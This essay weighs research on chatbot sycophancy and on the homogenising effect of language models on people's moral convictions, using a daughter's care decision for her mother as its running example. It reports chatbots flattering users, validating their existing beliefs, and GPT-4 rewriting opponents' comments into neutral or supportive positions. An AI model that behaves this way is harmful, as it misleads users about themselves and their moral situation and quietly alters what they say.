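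The tone of the reply, warm or machine-like, made no detectable difference to these judgments, and neither did participants' belief about whether a person or an AI had written it. But flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described the flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the daughter complains about her brother, she might think she has received an impartial judgment even though neither she nor the chatbot mentioned that he works nights.

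These results don't show that flattery made anyone surer than before. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so criticism may have lowered people's ratings as much as approval raised them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and they found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. The flattering and neutral groups also showed no detectable difference in intellectual humility.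 In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

This is the best evidence against the simple form of the entrenchment hypothesis. It suggests that much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. However, if people take neutral replies as approval, both of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots might have reinforced participants' views about equally. Asking participants just before and just after each conversation how sure they are would help settle this.

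These disputes also differ from the daughter's conviction. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked people to recall ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to leave room for beliefs to change. The daughter began with no doubt that placing her mother would be wrong, so flattery could hardly have made her more certain. It might affect her opinion of her brother more, or her willingness to ring him.

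### Signs of distortion in real conversations

Experiments use chatbots that researchers have adjusted to flatter or criticise. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had LLMs read and classify the conversations. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with Claude's maker, Anthropic.

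They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentic to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each problem. For value judgments, the classifier used four levels:

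- None: the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment.
- Mild: she occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: she regularly uses it to decide what is right or wrong, with requests like "tell me if I'm a good person".
- Severe: she systematically hands over her moral judgment, saying things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

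Severe cases were rare. For value judgments, the rate was above 1 in 10,000 conversations but below the 0.076% that the researchers found for beliefs about reality, or between roughly 150 and 1,140 conversations in the sample. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, about 0.5% of the total if all came from the same sample. Rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

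In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked the AI to judge them or someone they knew, with questions like "am I wrong". The AI called a partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, and users rarely objected. This combines deference with flattery, since a user may hand over the decision to an adviser that tends to repeat her own opinion. Flattery played a clearer part in distorting beliefs about reality, where the AI most commonly contributed by validating what the user already believed. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew over time, while in those about value judgments it mostly stayed the same.

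The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted following the AI's advice. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. They warn that distorted value judgments may still have occurred. A case would be detected only if the user realised she had made a judgment against her own values and said so before the conversation ended. A user who came to regret a decision months later would be unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot.

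### Moral learning or distortion

The four levels distinguish values clarification from distortion by who makes the judgment. If the daughter decides for herself that leaving her mother alone all day is a kind of neglect, the classifier should flag no problem, even though her view has changed. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that neither a change in behaviour nor deference is disempowering in itself, which leaves room for moral learning.

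But the classifier could miss some losses of conviction. It gives its best rating to an AI that offers several perspectives without judging. Williams's villagers began to doubt their way of life after hearing about other perspectives, even though nobody had imposed a judgment on them. If polite, open questions led the daughter to lose her concept of abandonment, the classifier would probably count the conversation as helping her clarify her values.

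The disempowerment rating could also raise false alarms. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to read his sister's letters, and the chatbot says yes and explains that she had trusted him with her keys. He asks about two more incidents, gets two more sound answers and apologises to her. His conversation might earn a moderate rating because he used the AI to tell right from wrong, even though he may have learned something about trust. The rating doesn't depend on whether the AI's moral advice was correct. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, so an AI that replaced a user's values with better ones would still risk disempowering that user.

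That standard is an awkward fit for convictions embedded in practice. The daughter learned filial duty from her family instead of discovering it for herself, and she might say it binds her whether or not it expresses who she is.

The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone kept returning with the same question. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a one-level error could mean rating a mild case as moderate. Claude's users may differ from other people, and its answers may differ from those of other chatbots.

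Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was much lower when there were signs that a value judgment or an action had actually gone against the user's values. So users may approve of this kind of help until they notice what has gone wrong, and a developer may already have counted their approval by then.

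### Who asks for moral and spiritual advice

Chatbot flattery is more likely to affect convictions embedded in practice if the people who hold them consult chatbots. Zheng et al. surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and asked how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who described themselves as more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, were more open to such advice.

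Of the explanations the researchers tested, the habit of consulting many sources best explained the link between religious practice and consulting AI. They measured this habit using 13 sources that were neither AI nor explicitly religious. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities explained a smaller part of the link. These were surveys, so they can't show that religious practice causes people to consult AI. Some respondents may also give high answers to every question about how often they do something.

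The two explanations imply different risks of entrenchment. Someone who asks a cousin and a colleague as well as a chatbot will probably hear some disagreement. The risk may be higher for people who see the chatbot as an authority, because flattery had a larger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* is less systematic but more detailed. It draws on about 5,370 posts, with comments, from 11 Reddit forums, including forums for Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. A Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby asked an AI to translate the Heart Sutra and saw no harm in it. A Christian worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered. Most people who commented on the subject in the Muslim and Christian forums doubted that LLMs were reliable, and one complained that ChatGPT gets fine distinctions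 in Islamic law wrong while sounding convincing.

Several users had noticed sycophancy themselves. One warned that ChatGPT mirrors what people want to hear and keeps reinforcing it, whereas the Bible tells them what they need to hear. Another said that ChatGPT had "basically convinced" them that Islam was contradictory, after a long exchange in which they tested religions for logical errors, but also felt that it had been confirming their own conclusions. ChatGPT may have been agreeing with a sceptic, even though the exchange could look like a chatbot arguing someone out of a religious belief.

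Some people who post on Reddit about AI and religion suspect chatbots of flattery, and this suspicion may protect them a little. But these people are not typical believers, and their posts can't show how the chatbots affected their convictions.

### Losing other people's correction

There is an argument that entrenchment may do harm even when it strengthens an inherited conviction, as when the daughter comes away surer that she must not abandon her mother. People who fear that AI will erode such convictions might see no loss in her case. None of these studies tested the argument.

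People who share a practice correct those who misapply its concepts, as well as those who drift away from its convictions. Suppose the daughter starts to think that even a week of respite care, in which a home looks after her mother while she rests, would be abandonment. She tells a chatbot, and it praises her loyalty. An aunt would have reminded her that her mother once spent a fortnight at the coast while a neighbour nursed the grandmother, and that nobody thought worse of her for it. Without that correction, the daughter might gradually come to see every hour away from the flat as abandonment, growing surer of her conviction as she applies it less well.

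The drift could also go the other way. She might stop sitting with her mother in the evenings, explain to the chatbot that they are both happier with the television, and be told that every family finds its own way. In both cases she would still say that abandoning a parent is wrong. But if she relied on the chatbot to tell her when she had misapplied the concept, and it agreed with her whatever she did, her judgments would no longer track the truth in Williams's sense, because she would make them even if they were false.

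The evidence is mixed on whether agreeable chatbots replace the people users would normally consult. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then asked them about a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. Compared with those who used the neutral chatbot, people who used the flattering one felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations).

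In the three-week study, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But they spent about as much time with other people, so they had not withdrawn from those who might correct them. The reported results don't show whether they brought up their dilemmas less often. On Reddit, one Buddhist described a grieving friend who now spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT and skipped their usual weekend visits to Buddhist centres. This fits the argument better, but it is one person's account of a friend, and grief alone might have kept the friend at home.

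The argument also depends on the community's corrections being mostly good. Aunts can flatter too, and they can all be wrong about the same thing. If they had taught the daughter that a good child never sleeps a full night, a chatbot that told her to rest would improve her idea of filial duty, even if it said so only to please her. But flattery supports good and bad departures from the aunts' teaching equally, so it can't help her tell them apart.

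The loss would matter most to people who have few others to correct them. If the daughter lives near her aunts, they will probably hear about the respite care and say what they think, but if she has moved abroad and calls them twice a year, she may discuss it only with the chatbot.

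## Whether many users' convictions become more alike

Other people besides the daughter take such questions to a chatbot. One might be a man in Leeds whose family has always thought it normal for parents to move into a nursing home when they need care, and who wonders whether he visits his father enough. If the same chatbot draws both towards the same position, their convictions will become more alike. This could happen to millions of people even if each changes too little for anyone to notice.

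### A model of convergence

Suppose each conversation moves a person's rating, x, a fraction w of the way towards the adviser's view, a. The new rating is

x + w(a − x)

This model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured w for convictions like the daughter's. Imagine two communities of equal size whose members rate how wrong it is to place a frail parent in a home, from 1 to 9. The average is 2 in the man's community and 8 in the daughter's. Everyone talks once to a chatbot whose view is 5, and with w at 0.2, each person moves a fifth of the way to that view. The averages become 2.6 and 7.4, so the gap falls from 6 points to 4.8. Differences within each community also shrink by a fifth, so the variance within each (the average squared distance from its mean) falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of what it was.

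Other advisers would have other effects, even with the same w.

| Adviser's view | New averages | Gap | Variance within each community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for everyone | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4.8 | 64% |
| The same as each user's | 2 and 8 | 6 | 100% |
| The average of the user's own community | 2 and 8 | 6 | 64% |
| 2.5 points more lenient than each user's | 1.5 and 7.5 | 6 | 100% |

The second adviser, an extreme case of sycophancy, mirrors each user and so produces no convergence. The fourth makes everyone more lenient, which may lead some people in the daughter's community to give up their conviction, but people still disagree as much as they did before. So a chatbot can unsettle people's convictions without making them more alike. Convergence can also happen without anyone losing confidence, for example if the daughter stays at 9 and someone who had never thought about care homes moves from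 4 to 6 and becomes surer of his view.

In this model, the gap falls to 4.8 whatever the chatbot's view is, as long as it is the same for everyone. But that view determines how far each community moves. If it is 2, the average in the man's community stays at 2, and the average in the daughter's falls from 8 to 6.8.

In the model, everyone moves by the same fraction, which is unlikely. Suppose two sisters both start at 8. If one ignores the chatbot and the other moves halfway to 5, they end up at 8 and 6.5 and now disagree. The model also treats changes as permanent. If they were, ten conversations would reduce the gap between the communities to about 0.6 points. But most of the effect of political persuasion faded within months, and the daughter's aunts may draw her back toward the family's view. If everyone moved halfway back to their family's original view between conversations, the gap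 would never settle below 5 points, however often they talked to the chatbot.

An experiment's instructions can also cause convergence. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it, so their results can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would make people's views more alike.

### What chatbots say

Researchers have mostly studied whether chatbots' answers are uniform, which is easier to measure than whether users' convictions are. A chatbot could give everyone the same answer and persuade nobody. It could also bring the daughter's and the man's convictions closer together with different answers, by telling her how tired carers get and him how lonely his father must be. Uniform answers are still a concern, because they make it more likely that users who do change their minds will move towards the same view.

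Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether an LLM's moral judgments vary with the language of the question as much as people's vary between countries. They used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask how justifiable acts such as divorce or tax cheating are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, each question ten times in each of the surveys' languages, and compared its average answers with those of people in each country.

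The model answered differently in different languages, but its answers best matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers also made WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ones) look closer to the rest of the world than the surveys do. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery, fare dodging and similar offences almost regardless of language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries, and these questions accounted for most of the convergence. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about this last group. They say the model was more restrictive than people outside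 WEIRD countries, but also that WEIRD populations accept these acts more, in which case answers close to theirs should have been more permissive.

Part of the compression comes from the researchers' use of one set of answers per language. Argentina, Chile and Mexico all got the same Spanish answers. English answers made up 86% of Kenya's score, and the same answers represented Britain and Australia. A Kenyan who writes in English and says nothing about herself might well get such an answer, so this isn't exactly a mistake. But the daughter has told her chatbot about her family, and its answers could reflect that.

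USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports on an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and other researchers at the University of Southern California. They reviewed studies from several fields and concluded that LLM output tends to reflect a "WHELM" perspective, meaning Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, it tends to favour individual freedom and fairness and give less weight to tradition, authority and community. The daughter's duty to her mother draws on tradition and family more than on freedom, so a chatbot with these leanings would probably be nearer to the man's view than to hers, and in the model her view would then change more than his.

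*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places people and LLMs on a single map by their value profiles. People fall into five broad types, and countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they have. LLMs from different developers sit close together at the edge of the map. The larger commercial ones are nearest the more optimistic and open-minded people, while the smaller open-source ones are more scattered.

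*Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays that people and LLMs wrote on the same questions. In 195 New York Times debates, 65% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the LLMs'. Most of the LLMs' arguments (77%) substantially overlapped with one that a person had made, but the LLMs kept repeating the same ones. The LLMs also hedged more. In debates with two clear sides, 63% of their essays took a strong stance, compared with 76% of people's essays.

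### What happens to people's words

People also use chatbots to rewrite their own arguments, which could make those arguments more alike before anyone changes their mind. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, studied this with 465 participants in India and the United States. Some wrote comments for online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote the comments to be "constructive", which the researchers defined as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. The researchers used a fixed instruction for most comments, but 51 participants chose their own and could ask for new versions until they were satisfied.

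GPT-4 also labelled the values in each passage, and two of the researchers checked and corrected its labels. The table shows how often each value appeared, as a percentage of all the values they identified. Here "benevolence" means concern for other people's welfare, and "universalism" means concern for equality and social justice.

| Value | All comments, original | All comments, rewritten | Opponents of same-sex marriage, original | Opponents of same-sex marriage, rewritten |
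|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 44.5% |

The rewriting often changed the conclusion too. In 91% of cases where GPT-4 altered the values in a comment by an opponent of same-sex marriage or Islam, it also made the comment more neutral or supportive. One Indian participant wrote that marriage is for having children and that legalising gay marriage would affect India's heritage and culture. GPT-4's version argued against both points, saying that many heterosexual couples have no children and that legalisation wouldn't necessarily affect India's culture. GPT-4's instructions specified which side the writer was on, so it did not simply misunderstand.

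A separate group of 180 people then read original and rewritten versions of comments by people who shared their country and stance, and chose the version closer to their own values. Overall, they chose the rewritten version about 60% of the time. American supporters of same-sex marriage chose it 68% of the time, and Americans with favourable views of Islam chose it 75% of the time. Opponents of same-sex marriage narrowly preferred the originals, choosing them 57% of the time in the United States and 53% in India.

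Shahid and colleagues emphasise that opponents favoured the originals more than supporters did. But opponents still chose the rewritten version nearly half the time, even though it had often weakened or reversed their position. Some may have liked its tone, since readers who chose rewritten comments sometimes praised them as better worded or less emotional. A person who likes how a comment sounds might post it under her own name without fully agreeing with it.

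The title says that LLMs "homogenize" values, but most of these figures show a shared shift, which could happen even if people's comments stayed as different from one another as before. There is some evidence that the two countries' comments converged. Universalism rose from 27.1% to 43.7% in the Indian comments and from 32.4% to 41.7% in the American ones, so the difference fell from about 5 points to 2. However, the small difference in benevolence grew slightly.

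Suppose the daughter writes to her brother, "You're abandoning Mum", and asks a chatbot to make it more constructive. It suggests, "I'm worried about Mum's wellbeing and would value your support." She may be as angry as ever, but her brother receives a generic message. If the whole family writes to each other this way, the younger members will have fewer chances to learn the concept of abandonment as the daughter did, by hearing which acts count as abandonment.

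### What people then believe

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review the evidence that LLMs make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. They have little evidence about changes in what people believe, which is informative because they believe the danger is serious.

The review cites much more evidence about text. When people use LLMs to polish their writing, it becomes harder to guess the writer's age, personality or politics. An earlier version of the review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), mentions that when Indians used an LLM to write about subjects such as food, their essays became more like those of Americans. People who used ChatGPT for creative tasks came up with more detailed ideas, but the ideas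 were more similar across participants.

Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an LLM that was biased for or against it, and their own opinions shifted towards the LLM's. This shows that an LLM can influence users' opinions, but not that it makes them more alike. If half the users had the favourable LLM and half had the unfavourable one, their opinions overall could have become more divided. Sourati and colleagues list the effects of sustained use among their open questions and say that longitudinal studies are lacking.

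A more recent experiment, Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), measured values directly. It had 200 American adults advise people in three real dilemmas and complete a questionnaire about their own values after each one. One dilemma came from a 23-year-old who was the main carer for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a lease two hours away. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

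The conversations still moved people in a common direction. People who talked with a chatbot gave more priority to personal values, such as independence and achievement, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others, than people who read the summary. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a questionnaire with a six-point scale, and was similar for all three chatbots. It came mainly from higher ratings for personal success, while the raw ratings for concern for others fell little, if at all. By the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had more or less disappeared.

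Rahman and colleagues then checked whether participants had become more like one another, and detected no convergence in which values they put first. Right after the conversation, those priorities were, if anything, slightly more varied than in the comparison group. By the end of the session, chatbot users had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but the difference between the groups arose partly because the comparison group had become more varied.

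Participants' advice didn't detectably converge either, even though each chatbot had said very similar things to different people. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, one chatbot's replies to different participants averaged about 0.89, while participants' messages to the chatbots averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Longer texts about the same dilemma probably score higher anyway, but the chatbots' fairly uniform answers still don't seem to have produced uniform advice. Participants picked up words and ideas from their own conversations and used them differently.

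Hewitt and colleagues also found no convergence when people discussed American policies with an LLM. But neither experiment rules it out. Both involved one short conversation, and a small effect might build up over years. Changes in spread are also harder to detect than changes in an average. A study that compared two groups once would need about 160 people in each for a good chance of detecting a standard deviation 20% smaller in one group, as in the model. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 700 in each. Rahman and colleagues had 50 in each group, though they gained some precision by measuring everyone more than once. They also measured general priorities, and a person can change her mind about care homes while valuing tradition as much as before.

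Chatbots may also affect people who never use them. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati suggests that if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way, he would feel pressure to do the same because it would seem more credible. Experiments on individual users would miss this. For example, if the views of the daughter's aunts had shifted too, they would no longer draw her back to her original view.

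### When convergence might be a gain

Some convergence is welcome. Deliberative polls bring Democrats and Republicans closer together over a weekend of discussion, and many people regard this as a success. It would be odd to praise that and condemn the same convergence after a conversation with a chatbot, unless something is wrong with how the chatbot produced it. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate. A brother and sister who can't agree on what their mother needs may leave her with nobody to look after her.

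Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, argues that LLMs could help people with difficult disagreements by giving them a low-risk place to test reasons and explore opposing views. The daughter, for example, could ask an LLM what can be said for a care home, which she might not dare ask her aunts. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) offers some evidence that this could moderate opinion. In its simulations, an LLM instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers and drew extreme views towards a more balanced position within the group. But the people were simulated, and the neutral LLM had less influence than one instructed to agree or disagree.

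Moderation is an improvement only if the truth is near the middle. Suppose half of a town thinks it is fine to beat servants and the other half thinks it is monstrous. A chatbot that brought everyone to "it depends on the circumstances" would improve the first half's views and worsen the second's. Whether 5 is a better rating than 8 for placing a frail parent in a home depends on what children owe their parents, and the fact that 5 lies between two communities' views is only weak evidence that it is better.

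Convergence can make a group less reliable even as it makes each member more reliable. Sourati and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who thought that people come to know a subject by hearing every variety of opinion about it. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time, each does better, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that the question has a correct answer and that people's errors are independent. Members of one community often share their errors, so the real loss would be smaller. Still, the example shows how consulting the chatbot could be reasonable for each person but make the group's judgment worse if everyone does it.

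### Whether different systems would preserve variety

Users' convictions could converge even if people use different chatbots, because the chatbots may not differ enough to prevent it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people in almost the same direction, and Hewitt and colleagues found that six models had very similar effects. *Do LLMs Have Values?* suggests an explanation, since the models it tested had similar values despite their different origins.

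Developers can make chatbots that differ more. Lyu and colleagues gave one chatbot a rule-based morality and another a utilitarian one, and their users' views moved apart. However, variety among chatbots does not necessarily preserve the existing differences between communities. If half the people in each community use a chatbot whose view is 3 and half use one whose view is 7, the average view they encounter is still 5, so the gap between the communities still falls from 6 to 4.8. New disagreements appear within each community, but they depend on which chatbot people happened to choose rather than how they grew up.

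The communities' convictions would stay distinct only if people used chatbots that resemble their own community, as they might with Volkman and Gabriels' mentors from different traditions. But LLMs aren't yet very good at representing particular groups. Sourati and colleagues say that an LLM instructed to answer as a member of a group often produces an outsider's stereotype. One model, asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, began by saying that it couldn't see the border. An LLM that plays a Vietnamese aunt might similarly mention filial piety much more often than the daughter's real aunts do.

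Daryani and her colleagues suggest that developers could train LLMs on more material from different languages and regions, and consult anthropologists and other experts who work with the communities concerned. They also suggest that raters could judge a model's answers by several cultural standards. According to the researchers, companies currently employ raters from many countries but train them to apply Western criteria.

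Even an accurate mentor for each community would have a drawback, because it would make the members' convictions more alike. In the third case in the table above, the communities stay 6 points apart, but the variance within each falls to 64%. One of the daughter's aunts thinks a fortnight of respite care is sensible and another would never allow it, and the daughter learned what counts as abandonment partly by listening to them argue. A mentor that gave every family the average aunt's opinion would protect the tradition from outsiders but make such arguments rarer.

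## When a changed conviction is a loss of moral knowledge

A mentor that replaced the two aunts' opinions with their average might leave the family knowing less about looking after old people, or it might correct an aunt who was wrong. Experiments with chatbots can't settle which, because they measure what people think and not whether it is true. Philosophers have studied how people lose knowledge, mostly with examples that have nothing to do with ethics. Their work suggests five questions to ask about someone whose moral conviction has changed:

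1. Was the conviction knowledge?
2. Is that knowledge now gone, or has it become unusable?
3. What removed it? The cause might be a true fact, a misleading argument, deference to the chatbot, or a loss of confidence that no single argument explains.
4. Did she gain anything in exchange, such as a better understanding of what she owes people?
5. Can she get it back?

A user whose conviction changes has lost moral knowledge only if she had some and now lacks it or can't use it. Other factors affect how much the loss matters. Losing a conviction for a week, for example, is much less serious than losing it for good.

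The cause of a changed conviction helps show whether moral knowledge was lost, but it isn't conclusive, because even true facts can mislead people. A chatbot might correctly tell the daughter that 90% of families with a parent in a certain home are satisfied with it. If the dissatisfied families have already moved their parents out, she could give up a sound conviction because of this fact. Deferring to the chatbot can also lead someone towards the truth or away from it, depending on whether its verdict is right.

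### Three versions of the daughter's case

In the first version, the daughter thinks of care homes as lonely places where people go to die, and changes her mind after visiting the cheerful one down the road.

In a second version, her mother begs to stay in the flat, and the only home with a free place is two hours away by train. Moving her there really would be abandonment. The chatbot argues that nobody can abandon a person without making her worse off, and that her mother can't be worse off for missing visits she would forget within the hour. The daughter can't find a mistake in this, so she gives up her conviction. (The mistake is that her mother enjoys a visit while it lasts and is frightened when nobody comes, whether or not she remembers any of it.)

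In a third version, the daughter's conviction was just as sound and nobody refuted it, but after a month of conversations she says only that everyone has a right to decide how to live. She would still agree that abandoning a parent is wrong, but the word "abandon" no longer comes to mind when she thinks about her mother.

| | False belief about homes | Bad argument | Rule about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
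| Was it knowledge? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it gone? | There was none to lose | Yes | Largely out of use |
| What removed it? | A true fact | A misleading argument | Restatement and lost confidence |
| Any gain? | She knows what the home is like | None at first | A rule she can explain to her brother |
| Can she regain it? | There is nothing to regain | Yes, if she sees the mistake | Yes, while her relatives still use the concept |

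The daughter with the false belief would have lacked knowledge even if her conviction had been true by luck. Suppose her mother panics in unfamiliar rooms, so that moving her would have been wrong for a reason the daughter never considered. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973) describes a similar case in *Thought, Selections*. Mary's friend Mr Nogot shows her his ownership certificate for a Ford, and she concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. Unknown to her, someone has just repossessed Nogot's car, but another friend, Mr Havit, does own one. Mary's conclusion is true and she has good reason to believe it, but she doesn't know it. Harman explains this with the principle that reasoning can't give people knowledge if it depends on a false step.

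People often have more than one ground for a belief, though. Harman imagines a man who thinks that gravity pulls the mercury down his barometer and then pulls the rain out of the sky. His theory is wrong, but he can still know that rain is coming because he also knows that a falling barometer normally goes with rain. The daughter might also have had a false theory about care homes and a sound sense that somebody must keep her mother company. After her visit, she should then give up only the theory. If she decides that the home is so cheerful that it no longer matters whether she comes, she has lost some knowledge by learning a fact.

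Pryor makes a similar point about communities in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge* (2009). If people could use a thick concept only by relying on false factual assumptions, they had no knowledge to lose when they gave it up. Pryor distinguishes this from the loss Williams described, in which people stop caring about a distinction without finding any error in their earlier judgments. His example is "cad". Someone today can understand the word and see that John fits it, but she will probably say "John is a cad" with some irony, because she no longer has the concerns that once gave the word its point. In Pryor's view, the judgment may still be true, but she doesn't believe it in the way knowledge requires.

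The daughter with the rule about autonomy is close to this state. When she mentions the home, her mother says, "Don't mind me, do whatever's easiest." Her aunts would know that this isn't permission. The daughter, following her rule, may take it as a decision and act on it. The rule also helps little with a cousin's father, who can no longer say what he wants. But it does better than her old conviction with a neighbour who wants to move into a home because her friends live there. So the daughter has gained something, and we would need to look at a range of such cases to tell whether she judges better or worse overall.

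A further difficulty, described in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), is that someone who knows what she ought to do can always ask whether to go by that "ought" or by a slightly different one. The daughter could know that moving her mother would be abandonment and still wonder whether to base her decision on that or on autonomy. A test of how she sorts cases would show no loss of knowledge, so researchers would also need to ask which considerations she used.

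### Knowing what one can't argue for

The table is based on the assumption that the daughter's sound conviction was knowledge, although she can't define abandonment or answer an objection to her view. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives the best reason to accept this in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022), where he argues that people recognise moral properties in much the same way as they recognise other things. Most of us can tell a careless driver from a careful one, or a friendly remark from a hostile one, without reasoning step by step. An expert chess player can see that black is winning. These people are responding to evidence, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

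Williamson argues that we are usually surer of a moral judgment about a particular case than of any general principle that might support it. He uses this against the many philosophers who think such judgments must depend on principles. On their view, somebody who judges that it was wrong to poison Alex has noticed some feature of the poisoning and believes that everything with that feature is wrong. But a simple principle about poisoning will have exceptions, such as poisoning Hitler in 1939. And to check a principle, people have to imagine a case that fits it and ask whether the act would be wrong, which takes the same ability to recognise wrongness that the principle was supposed to replace.

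If he is right, the daughter doesn't need a theory of abandonment to know that her cousin abandoned his father. It also matters little that she would have thought otherwise had she grown up in the family in Leeds. Williamson discusses the objection that nobody knows slavery is wrong, because anyone raised in a society that approved of it would have approved of it too. He replies that anyone raised among flat-earthers would have thought the earth was flat, yet we still know it's round. A person's belief can be knowledge if she couldn't easily have been wrong in similar circumstances, which philosophers call being safe from error, and a completely different childhood is too remote to count as similar.

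The man in Leeds can say the same about his own belief, and both of them may be right. Williamson points out that the same kind of act can be wrong in one society and acceptable in another, and that people may be reliable judges of the society they know. In Leeds, where everyone expects to move into a home eventually and old friends may already live there, a father need not take the move to mean that his son wants nothing more to do with him. In the daughter's family, her mother might take it that way. Each would be mistaken only if they applied their belief to the other's family.

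This defence has limits. Williamson argues that people know some moral truths if there are any, so he won't convince anyone who thinks there are none. He also accepts that some recognitional abilities are unreliable. The daughter may reliably recognise clear cases of abandonment but not borderline ones. If she might easily have picked up the stricter aunt's view of respite care instead of the more relaxed aunt's, she doesn't know which of them is right.

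Williamson's main example is also the thin concept *wrong*, whereas Williams thought knowledge was more plausible for thick concepts. If people can recognise wrongness directly, the daughter could stop thinking in terms of abandonment and still see that it would be wrong to leave her mother two hours away. She would then have lost less than Williams's argument suggests, if she still looked at her mother's situation instead of only applying a rule to it.

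### How misleading evidence removes knowledge

According to a long tradition, reflection only exposes error. Anyone who holds this view will agree that the daughter lost nothing when she learned what the home was like. But they will probably say that she lost nothing to the bad argument either, and they may argue that if her conviction couldn't survive five minutes of questioning, it was never knowledge.

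This sets a standard that ordinary knowledge can't meet. In one of Harman's examples, you see your friend Donald off at the airport in June, and he says he's spending the summer in Italy. In July, you know he's there. But Donald wants you to think he's in California, so he writes letters saying he is and has someone mail them from San Francisco. Once you read the letters, you are no longer justified in thinking he's in Italy, so you no longer know it, although he's still there and you remember the airport as well as ever. It would be strange to conclude that you never knew it, since a determined friend could send false letters about almost anything.

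The example involves no thick concepts, no examination of a way of life and no comparison with a second society, so the daughter can lose moral knowledge even if Williams was completely wrong about reflection. This kind of loss is also easier to reverse. If Donald confesses, you regain your knowledge, even though you remember why you were misled, whereas people who lose a concept in the way Moore describes can't recover it in that way.

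A bad argument can destroy a person's knowledge. The dissertation *Defeasible Knowledge* notes that misleading evidence often does this simply because the person stops believing, as the daughter did. It's more controversial whether she would have lost her knowledge if she had kept her belief but could no longer justify it.

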